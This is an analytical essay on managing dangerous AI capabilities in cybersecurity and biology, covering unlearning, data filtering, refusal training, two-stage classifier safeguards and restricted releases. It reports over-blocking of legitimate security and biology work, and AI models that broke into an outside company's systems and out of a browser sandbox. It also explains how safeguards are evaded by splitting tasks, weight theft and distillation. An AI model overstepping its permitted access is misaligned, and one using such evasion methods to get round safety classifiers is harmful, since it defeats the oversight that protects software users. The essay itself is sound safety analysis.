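Removing a whole skill can also leave a related skill intact. In *Reveal and Release* (2025), researchers made a model unlearn programming. It then solved none of the problems in a strict coding test on its first try but could still do school mathematics, even though earlier work had found that code and mathematics use overlapping parts of a network. However, the retain set came from the same collection of mathematics problems as the test, so the training directly protected the skill that the researchers measured.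 They could do this because they knew which skill they wanted to keep, whereas a developer of a general model would have to list in advance every useful skill related to exploit-building.

The strongest evidence that removal can leave a model's other abilities largely intact comes from data filtering, where several studies found little or no loss outside the filtered subject. But the models in those studies were small and could not do the long programming and research jobs that people now give to frontier models. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how well a frontier model does such jobs after losing its security or biology knowledge.

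### Badly drawn bodies

In a second case, ordinary users noticed the damage to an image generator. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, having trained it on pictures from LAION-5B, a huge public collection, after filtering out sexual images. A classifier estimated how likely each picture was to be unsafe, and according to the model card the company kept only pictures with a score below 10%.

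Users soon complained that the new model was worse at drawing people. Stability AI released version 2.1 two weeks later and said in the announcement that the filter had drastically reduced the number of people in the training data. For version 2.1, the company trained the model further with the filter's threshold raised to 98%.

These documented facts show that an overcautious filter removed ordinary photographs of people. They don't show that a model needs to train on images of naked bodies to draw clothed ones. That idea is plausible, since art students learn anatomy by drawing nudes, but a filter that removed only sexual images might have done little harm. Version 2.0 also used a different text encoder, the part that interprets the user's prompt, so some of the complaints may have had nothing to do with the filter.

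The cause is less clear for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which came out in June 2024. Users shared pictures of women lying on grass with missing or fused limbs, and many blamed the removal of sexual images. Stability AI did filter out explicit content, according to its research paper on version 3. When the company released version 3.5 that October, it conceded that Medium had not fully met its standards, but it did not blame the filter. Medium was also fairly small and had a new design, and either could have contributed. The filter may have removed harmless pictures of people lying down, which would explain why that pose went so badly wrong, but this is a guess. To find out, someone would have to train the model twice, once with the filter and once without.

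### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The protective value of finding software flaws is easier to quantify. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

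Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It keeps running totals on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the May totals in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
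| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. The November figures include flaws that other Claude models found. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produces, before anyone has checked it. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, and some of those will be false alarms. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

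Most of the delay in fixing flaws comes from work that people have to do. Outside security firms reproduce a flaw and write a report, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a fix. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By October, it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

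Critics think the benefit is much smaller than the headline numbers suggest. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's itemized public ledger and calls this "a staggering failure". His comparison of the 217 with all 37,966 candidates is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. His other figures are harder to dismiss. Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and Garrity had warned that delays make it more likely that someone else will find and fix the flaws first. He also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence of exploitation for only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers, though it could also mean that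 maintainers fixed them in time.

The quality of the reports varies too. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, had assessed 34 of Anthropic's 45 reports. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity. Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings are real, but security firms it hires made that judgement, and the figure includes bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix.

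Even on the critics' numbers, the skill has some protective value. *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes another search, of 25 projects, in which Claude found protections that had silently stopped working and weaknesses that led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Finding a flaw protects users only once it is fixed, so the 629 known repairs that Anthropic attributes to the open-source effort by November are a better figure to weigh against the risk than 37,966. The 629 repairs don't include those the partners made to their own software.

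### Whether defenders need working exploits

A developer might hope to keep bug-finding, which produces most of these repairs, and remove only exploit-building. Some evidence suggests this would lose little. Opus 4.7 could almost never complete a Firefox exploit, but companies used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code within three weeks, according to Anthropic. This patching went much faster than the open-source work, in large part, Anthropic says, because the companies didn't have to wait for volunteers.

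Exploits are still useful for deciding what to fix first. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that forges certificates. An attacker could use it to put up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors, so the flaw is clearly serious. Security firms and maintainers now spend much of their time sorting serious flaws from trivial ones, and a model that could find bugs but not test them might add to the backlog faster than people could clear it. A failed attempt to build an exploit is weaker evidence, since the flaw may be harmless or the model may not be good enough to exploit it.

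### Writing safe code without knowing the attack

Removing knowledge of attacks could also make a model's ordinary code less safe, because writing secure code largely means imagining what an attacker might send to the program. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, illustrates this. When computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived so that the sender can resend the rest. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. The missing check mattered only if someone deliberately sent a false report.

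According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview found that an attacker could exploit this flaw. If the start is about two billion positions away from where it should be, OpenBSD's arithmetic overflows, and the system treats the same number as both below one limit and above another. It then deletes the last entry in a list, tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashes. A reviewer who assumes that other machines always send valid numbers would approve this code. A model that no longer considered how an attacker might exploit code might approve it too, and might write similar code itself.

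This argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. RMU's effect on the computer security exam is some evidence for it, though answering exam questions is very different from reviewing code. A proper test would give a model the same programming tasks before and after removal and count the exploitable flaws in the code it wrote. It would also have both versions review code with known flaws. The result might depend on how much the developer removed, since a model could lose the ability to exploit a browser and still write code that checks its inputs.

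Anthropic left only deliberate cyber practice out of Claude Opus 5's training, so the model's strong coding scores are weak evidence of how much performance a model would lose if its developer removed the cyber skills it learns from other training.

### Which skills are cheap to remove

Removal does the least harm when it targets specific facts that few people need for anything good. Li and colleagues give the history of biological weapons programmes as an example, and think a model could lose it without becoming noticeably worse at general biology or at helping to develop countermeasures. Removing detailed virology does more harm, because vaccine researchers use the same facts and a careless method also removes the basic virology that students need. But those researchers are a small group, and most other users would hardly notice the loss.

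Removing a model's ability to find software flaws is one of the bigger losses. The skill is closest to programming, which is one of the main things people buy these models for, and anyone who maintains software can use it for protection. Removing the ability to complete the last stage of building an exploit would probably do less harm, judging by the repairs companies made with Opus 4.7, though defenders would lose a good way of telling which flaws are urgent. Researchers have studied persuasive writing much less, but losing it would probably do a lot of harm too, since it is hard to see how a model could write a good job application without it.

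Li and colleagues similarly thought their removal method was more promising for biology than for cybersecurity, where most knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. They also built a test of chemistry knowledge but did not try to remove that knowledge, because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

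## Keeping the skill and blocking its harmful use

Removing a model's ability to find bugs would also take it away from the programmers and defenders who rely on it. A developer can instead leave the skill in the model and try to block its harmful use, mainly through refusal training and safety classifiers. The argument's third premise is that these measures reduce the harm enough.

### Refusal training and safe completions

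To train a model to refuse, a developer typically collects harmful requests, writes suitable refusals and fine-tunes the model to produce them. Reinforcement learning can then reward the model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Neither step penalises the model for being able to do harmful tasks, so it can learn which requests to decline without losing the underlying knowledge. That is why Łucki and colleagues could restore most of a refusal-trained model's score on hazardous biology with ten harmless examples.

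Refusal training stops most people who simply ask for harmful help. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports a test of Mythos 5, without the extra classifiers, on single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave no harmful help in 97.09% of cases, but about one request in 34 got some help even though nobody was trying to trick the model. It wrongly declined only 0.03% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards safer and more useful answers, notes that safety built around refusals can be "shallow and brittle".

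Refusals are a poor fit for dual-use requests because an attacker and a defender may type the same words. The model has to infer the user's intent from those words and then either help fully or not at all. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's alternative, which is to judge the safety of the answer instead of the user's intent. During fine-tuning, the model learns to reason about a written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to how much harm they could do, and rewards helpful ones. It can also reward answers that help indirectly, for example by pointing the user to a safer way of reaching the same goal.

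With safe completions, someone who asks how attackers exploit a type of memory error might get an explanation of the error and advice on preventing it, but no working attack. OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained to give safe completions, with its earlier model o3, and also ran controlled experiments. The training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and more helpful, and the remaining failures were less severe.

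Limiting detail works best when a general answer is useful and only the specifics are dangerous, as with many questions about biology. It helps less with exploits, because a defender may need a complete one to judge how serious a flaw is. A vague answer, like a refusal, leaves the skill in the model's weights.

### The two-stage check in Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released on 9 June 2026, are the clearest example of keeping a skill while blocking its harmful use. Fable 5 has a two-stage check for cybersecurity.

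In the first stage, a probe screens all traffic. A probe is a small detector trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A high score means the activations resemble those the model produces in harmful exchanges. The model computes its activations anyway, so the score takes little extra computation.

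When the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model examines it. That model's judgment and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. This is much cheaper than having a language model read everything, but the second stage never sees what the probe misses:

share of harmful exchanges stopped = share the probe flags × share of those that the second stage blocks

If the probe flagged 99% of harmful requests and the second stage blocked 97% of those, the system would stop about 96% overall. The probe therefore has to err on the side of flagging too much, and the second stage can clear some of the false alarms.

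Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of harmful cyber exchanges, which it altered to resemble the bypass attempts that worried it most. It then added attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools, because they make large-scale abuse possible.

When the system blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user about the switch. Customers who reach the model through their own software get an error that gives the reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards. According to CyberScoop, in one test it could reproduce nearly 80% of known vulnerabilities with its safeguards off and about 1% with them on.

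Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more uplift on cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This is a weaker claim than saying it gives them no uplift at all.

### Four categories and a safety margin

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, according to how much they offer attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, worms, sabotage of power or water systems, sending stolen data to an attacker | Block |
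| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised trial attacks), exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block, until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, investigating a break-in | Allow |

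Work in the second category is routine for security professionals. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful uses in this category differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the exchange can't check either, because an attacker can claim to have permission just as a legitimate user can.

The precautionary blocks in the third category come from what Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". The company sets the classifier to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, knowing that this will stop some requests that are probably harmless. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

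Harmful requests are presumably rare, so a margin like this would mostly interrupt harmless sessions. Suppose a million sessions include 100 by attackers. A classifier that catches 99 of the attackers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else will interrupt about 20,000 harmless sessions. Only about one in 200 flagged sessions would involve an attacker.

The boundary between the two dual-use categories is also hard to apply. Whether finding a flaw counts as high-risk depends on whether other models could find it, but a classifier has to judge a request to check code before anyone knows what flaws the code contains. The boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, so a request that Fable 5 should block in June might be one it should allow in December.

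### How Anthropic moved the line

Anthropic has redrawn the line several times since June. The table shows the main changes for cybersecurity.

| Release (2026) | Finding flaws in source code | Finding flaws in compiled programs | Building exploits | Cyber interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Blocked if difficult, and often if easy | Blocked | Blocked | Baseline |
| Opus 5, July | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | About 85% fewer expected |
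| Fable 5.1, September | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | About 60% fewer per session |

The first change broadened the blocking. While a US government restriction kept Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch a behaviour that Amazon researchers had reported. It blocks that behaviour in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws that Amazon's researchers reported Fable 5 finding, so the classifier inconveniences programmers to block help that attackers could get elsewhere.

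Three weeks after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let everyone use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the same change for Fable 5.1, the stronger model. Requests to Fable 5.1 for penetration testing, exploit building and finding flaws in compiled programs still go to Opus models. Anthropic also gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it was better at cyber tasks than its predecessor, so the drop in interventions must come from the new permission and more precise classifiers.

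The announcement describes the 60% figure as a reduction in false positives in one place and as a reduction in interventions in another. The two differ because some interventions are correct, but they would be almost equal if nearly all interventions were false alarms, as in the example of a million sessions.

In biology, Fable 5 started out with an even broader block, which sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the underlying model could predict, better than specialised protein models, how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The company had not explicitly trained this skill. The viruses in the test carry gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

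Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed that block in August. A written set of rules defines what the classifier should flag and allow. Anthropic rewrote the rules to spell out harmless uses, asked experts to comment, used the rules to produce new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, mostly for everyday health questions and schoolwork.

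Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Harmful and useful work can be nearly identical in these fields. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, so the people with the most to gain from the skill still could not use it.

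These changes show a practical advantage of classifiers over removing the capability. A developer can retrain a small detector in weeks and leave the main model alone. Anthropic also admits that the early blocks were broad partly because waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Some of the over-blocking therefore resulted from the decision to launch early and is not inherent in this kind of safeguard.

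### Source code and compiled programs

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. A company that sells software usually keeps the source code and ships only the binary. Someone who has a commercial program's source code therefore probably works on the program and can fix it, while an outsider looking for a way in has to work from the binary. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic says it draws its line between the two because searching binaries is more often an attacker's technique, while finding bugs in source code is a normal part of writing secure software.

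The line between source code and binaries is also practical, because a classifier can usually tell from an exchange which one the model is reading, but not who the user is or how hard a flaw will be to find. On a sample of real requests graded by a language model, Opus 5's safeguards blocked far less source-code work than Fable 5's and only slightly less work on binaries.

The line fails to separate attackers from defenders in open-source software, because anyone can download the code. The old flaws that Mythos Preview found were in FreeBSD and FFmpeg, which are both open source. An attacker can ask Opus 5 to search such projects for flaws, which it does nearly as well as Mythos 5. The classifiers should then block requests to turn a flaw into an exploit. That stops a novice, but a skilled attacker could write the exploit without the model.

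Anthropic replies that finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers overall. It points out that security researchers have long held this view about finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly, and that the US government agrees. But responsible disclosure means telling the maintainer, which an attacker who finds a flaw with Opus 5 won't do. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on defenders searching the same code sooner or more thoroughly than attackers, and on maintainers fixing the flaws that defenders report. The backlog of unpatched reports from Anthropic's own scanning is a reason to doubt that maintainers will do so.

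The line also blocks some defenders. A hospital that wants to check a medical device may have only the binary, because the manufacturer won't share the source code. Malware analysts also work mostly with binaries. Anthropic lists taking malware apart as a benign use, so its classifier has to distinguish someone studying how a virus works from someone looking for a vulnerability in a commercial program, even though both may use the same tools and ask similar questions. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for searching binaries, and it offers exemptions to verified defenders.

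### How much harmful use the safeguards stop

The best evidence on long tasks comes from ExploitBench, the Chrome exploit test. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns out of a maximum of 300. The system card does not report how much of an exploit the model had built by then. On four other cyber tests, Anthropic says the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress.

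Those tests involve a model working openly on an attack, while a real attacker would try to hide it. Anthropic therefore built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards. The attacker gets up to 400 turns with the target model, can go back and try again after being blocked, and can split a task into smaller pieces. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57% with their usual safeguards in place. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%.

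This is a large improvement, but the tasks were fairly simple. Anthropic chose ones that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually do, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. A person who wanted one of these tasks done in June could have used Opus 4.8 with a better than even chance of success. Strong safeguards on the best model protect only against misuse that requires that model, because for any other task people can use the least protected model that can do it.

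Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the safeguards. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work and produced no universal bypass, meaning one that would unlock most or all cyber tasks at once. But that contest used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and participants could not heavily automate their attacks or rewind after a block. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Testers have still bypassed safeguards of this kind on some tasks, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

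In 2025, Anthropic required its safeguards against weapons of mass destruction to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". It expects Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand continuous attack by top experts for several days, and to be repaired quickly if somebody publishes a universal bypass. Several days is long enough to discourage most criminals, but not an intelligence agency, which would be very unlikely to publish a bypass it found.

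### How much legitimate work they block

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's new safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and were "stricter than would be ideal". That average includes people who use the model for spreadsheets and legal contracts. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had sent his routine work, including incident response, detection and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own list puts incident response among the benign uses. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

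The system card also reports that Fable 5 wrongly refused only 0.01% of harmless requests when Anthropic tested it without product-specific instructions, but this is weak evidence against these complaints. The test used single questions, while a security analyst may be in the middle of a long investigation. Most of the 16 policy areas it covered have nothing to do with software security. It also counted only refusals, so it would probably not count a question that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place.

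Comparing the two configurations on the same work is a better measure. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Their weights are identical, so the five-point difference comes from the safeguards and from chance. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks on which the safeguards intervened, which probably lowered Fable's score. Five points is a noticeable loss on a test of ordinary skill, and Anthropic had already made the classifiers more precise.

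Unlike the damage from removing a skill, the loss from blocking it can be reversed and need not affect everyone. Anthropic can restore the full skill for a particular customer by changing a setting, and it can correct a bad rule without training a new model. A blocked user also usually gets an answer from a fallback model that is good at most things, but for security and biology, that model is weakest at what the user wanted.

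### When blocking is enough

These results support the third premise only if the developer controls the weights. Fable 5's classifiers run on servers that Anthropic controls, so someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biology skills without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe such states are currently making this a priority.

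Distillation is a slower way around the same protection. A competitor can train its own model on Fable 5's outputs and release it without safeguards, and the safeguards on Fable 5 cannot affect how that copy is used. Fable 5 has classifiers to detect attempts at distillation, and Anthropic strengthened its defences in Fable 5.1.

Detection also has to work on long tasks, and early in them. A classifier that flags ransomware only when the program is finished doesn't prevent much. The ExploitBench result is encouraging about whether Fable 5's safeguards detect an attack, but less encouraging about how early they detect it.

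Finally, misuse must be hard to split into innocent-looking parts. Suppose an attacker divides a task into n pieces, and each has an independent chance c of triggering a block. The chance of getting every piece through is

P(all pass) = (1 − c)ⁿ

Splitting a harmful request into pieces helps an attacker only when the pieces look much more innocent than the whole. A single request with a 95% chance of being blocked gets through 5% of the time. If the attacker splits it into ten pieces that each have a 30% chance of being blocked, all ten get through only about 3% of the time. If each piece has a 10% chance of being blocked, all ten get through about 35% of the time.

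Safeguards can make that harder by considering the pieces together. One testing company, 10a Labs, found that the classifiers recognised the pattern of an attack once enough parts had appeared. Anthropic's reviewers saw the model itself do something similar when a simulated user asked for the components of an online influence campaign one at a time. Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones added up to. Anthropic also began keeping data from its strongest models for 30 days to catch attacks spread over many requests. But if an attacker sends the parts to several companies' models, nobody can piece the attack together unless the companies share their records.

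Harmful use of a skill is easier to detect when more of the work involved looks dangerous. Building an exploit involves prolonged activity with few innocent explanations outside security work, so a classifier has a good chance of detecting it. Misuse of virology is harder to detect because a series of ordinary questions about immunology can add up to something harmful. Misuse of persuasive writing is harder still to detect because a classifier can't tell a sincere campaign letter from a false one by its style.

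Publishing the weights removes nearly all of this protection. People who download an open-weight model can run it without a classifier. The developer can't switch them to a weaker model, review their past requests or send them an improved classifier when the first one fails. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but a little fine-tuning can undo it. A company that plans to publish a model with a dangerous skill therefore can't rely on the evidence from Fable 5, however well its classifiers work on its own servers. It has to remove the skill durably before release, keep the weights private, or justify giving the skill to everyone.

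## Withholding the model or limiting who may use it

A developer that doubts its safety classifiers are good enough can instead keep the model away from most people or stop training it. There are four ways to do this, and all leave the existing dangerous capability in the model.

| Form | What it protects against | How long the protection lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Misuse by anyone outside the company | Until someone steals the weights or builds an equal model |
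| Delayed release | Misuse before defenders and safeguards are ready | Until the release, or until an equal model appears elsewhere |
| Release to vetted users | Misuse by people the developer has not approved | Until an approved user leaks access, or an equal model appears elsewhere |
| Halt to further training | Growth of the skill, and accidents during training | Until training resumes |

Companies often combine these measures, for example by delaying a public release while vetted users work with the model. Only halting training reduces the danger inside the company, and it doesn't reduce the danger from models that already exist.

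### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it delayed wider release and gave vetted organisations access through Project Glasswing. These were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws and to stage trial attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

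Anthropic expected such skills to spread before long, possibly to less careful developers, and wanted defenders to patch the most important software first. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped eventually to offer everyone models of the same class once it had safeguards, including classifiers, that could block their most dangerous outputs.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations, many in power, water and healthcare, from more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A week after this announcement, Fable 5 was released to the public with its cyber skills blocked. It is in the same class as Mythos Preview, which had been announced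 only nine weeks earlier.

The versions without those blocks stayed restricted. In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply to use models with fewer safeguards. The programme now has three levels of access, and the Glasswing partners are moving to one called Specialized Access. An emergency project for a few dozen organisations has become something like a permanent licensing system run by Anthropic.

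### What defenders did with the time

A head start protects a piece of software only if

time to find the flaw + time to report it + time to fix it + time to install the fix < head start

The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model without safeguards, which Anthropic guessed in June could happen within six to twelve months.

Companies that own their code can start fixing a flaw without having to report it first. According to Anthropic, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws a month into the project. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. These are the partners' own figures, but they suggest the time was useful to them.

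Open-source software did much worse. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The company pointed out that the industry usually gives maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and that many of those periods had only just begun. By November they had all ended, but at least 967 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported by 22 May still had no known patch. Some of these were probably false alarms or duplicates.

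The flaws may also be less serious than they first seemed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written about five months into the project, compares Claude's severity ratings with those of the maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers had also patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic told them.

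The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he complains that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic answers that publishing an unpatched flaw would put users at risk. That is true, but withholding the details also means that outsiders can check the results only slowly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of disinformation and spam, and says both had "elements of a publicity stunt". But a restriction can benefit a company and still be justified, and the flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox were real whatever Anthropic's motives were.

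### Gemini 4 Argon and Astra

On 30 September, Google restricted access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, withholding it from the public "for now", according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In July, Google DeepMind's Helen King had told Axios, in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), that the company would not launch a model without suitable safeguards if it reached one of Google's critical capability levels, and that none had done so yet. Google's safety framework treats access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity organisations as a "low-risk" restricted release, so a model too dangerous for the public could still go to them. That makes sense only if Google chooses these users well and they keep their access secure.

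OpenAI gave more detail about its model Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a threshold in its safety framework that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
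- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal

OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It had already stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after other OpenAI models broke into an outside company's systems in July. OpenAI wanted time to secure its research environments and monitor more of what its models did there, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

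By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but the security flaws it was tested on might have been in its training data, so OpenAI tried it on 20 newer ones in the same browser engine. While attacking these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In another test, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

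OpenAI nevertheless planned to release Astra soon. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for ordinary users, and it limited access to the most advanced cyber skills to a small group of testers. Other defenders would get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme. Less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI decided the model was safe enough to release. None of the measures it announced would remove the model's cyber skills. Its reason for the pause was that its protections had fallen behind.

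In May, Anthropic gave a similar reason for not yet releasing models like Mythos Preview, writing that no company had strong enough safeguards. All three companies presented withholding as temporary. They wanted time to develop safeguards, and Anthropic also wanted time for patches, so the benefit of a delay depends on how fast that work goes.

### The order against Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic, the developer, had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

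The government cited national security, but its letter did not specify the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause turned out to be the Amazon researchers' report on the flaws they had got Fable 5 to find. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic later found that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also objected that a general rule of recalling products over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting the order lifted, but it accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

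Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after government approval on 26 June. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the withdrawal on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong people.

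Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic added the classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report. It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing for joint research. It also began drafting a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same.

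Many security experts thought the order did more harm than good. Nearly 150 signed an open letter against it, organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Stamos told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the order set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders have to obey such a policy and attackers don't. In *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, said that the United States also hurts itself when its allies' power grids and banks lose the best defensive tools. He compared the order to the American export controls on encryption in the early 1990s, which the Clinton administration later loosened.

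Defenders did lose a tool, as the critics said, but the loss was probably modest. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked much of the work that security professionals do. Losing the unblocked Mythos 5 mattered more, but few organisations had it, and the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so the Glasswing partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. Stokel-Walker's examples of the potential loss to defenders, from Mozilla and Cloudflare, both involve work with earlier models. The stronger complaint is about uncertainty, because a hospital or bank can hardly build its defences around a model that may suddenly become unavailable.

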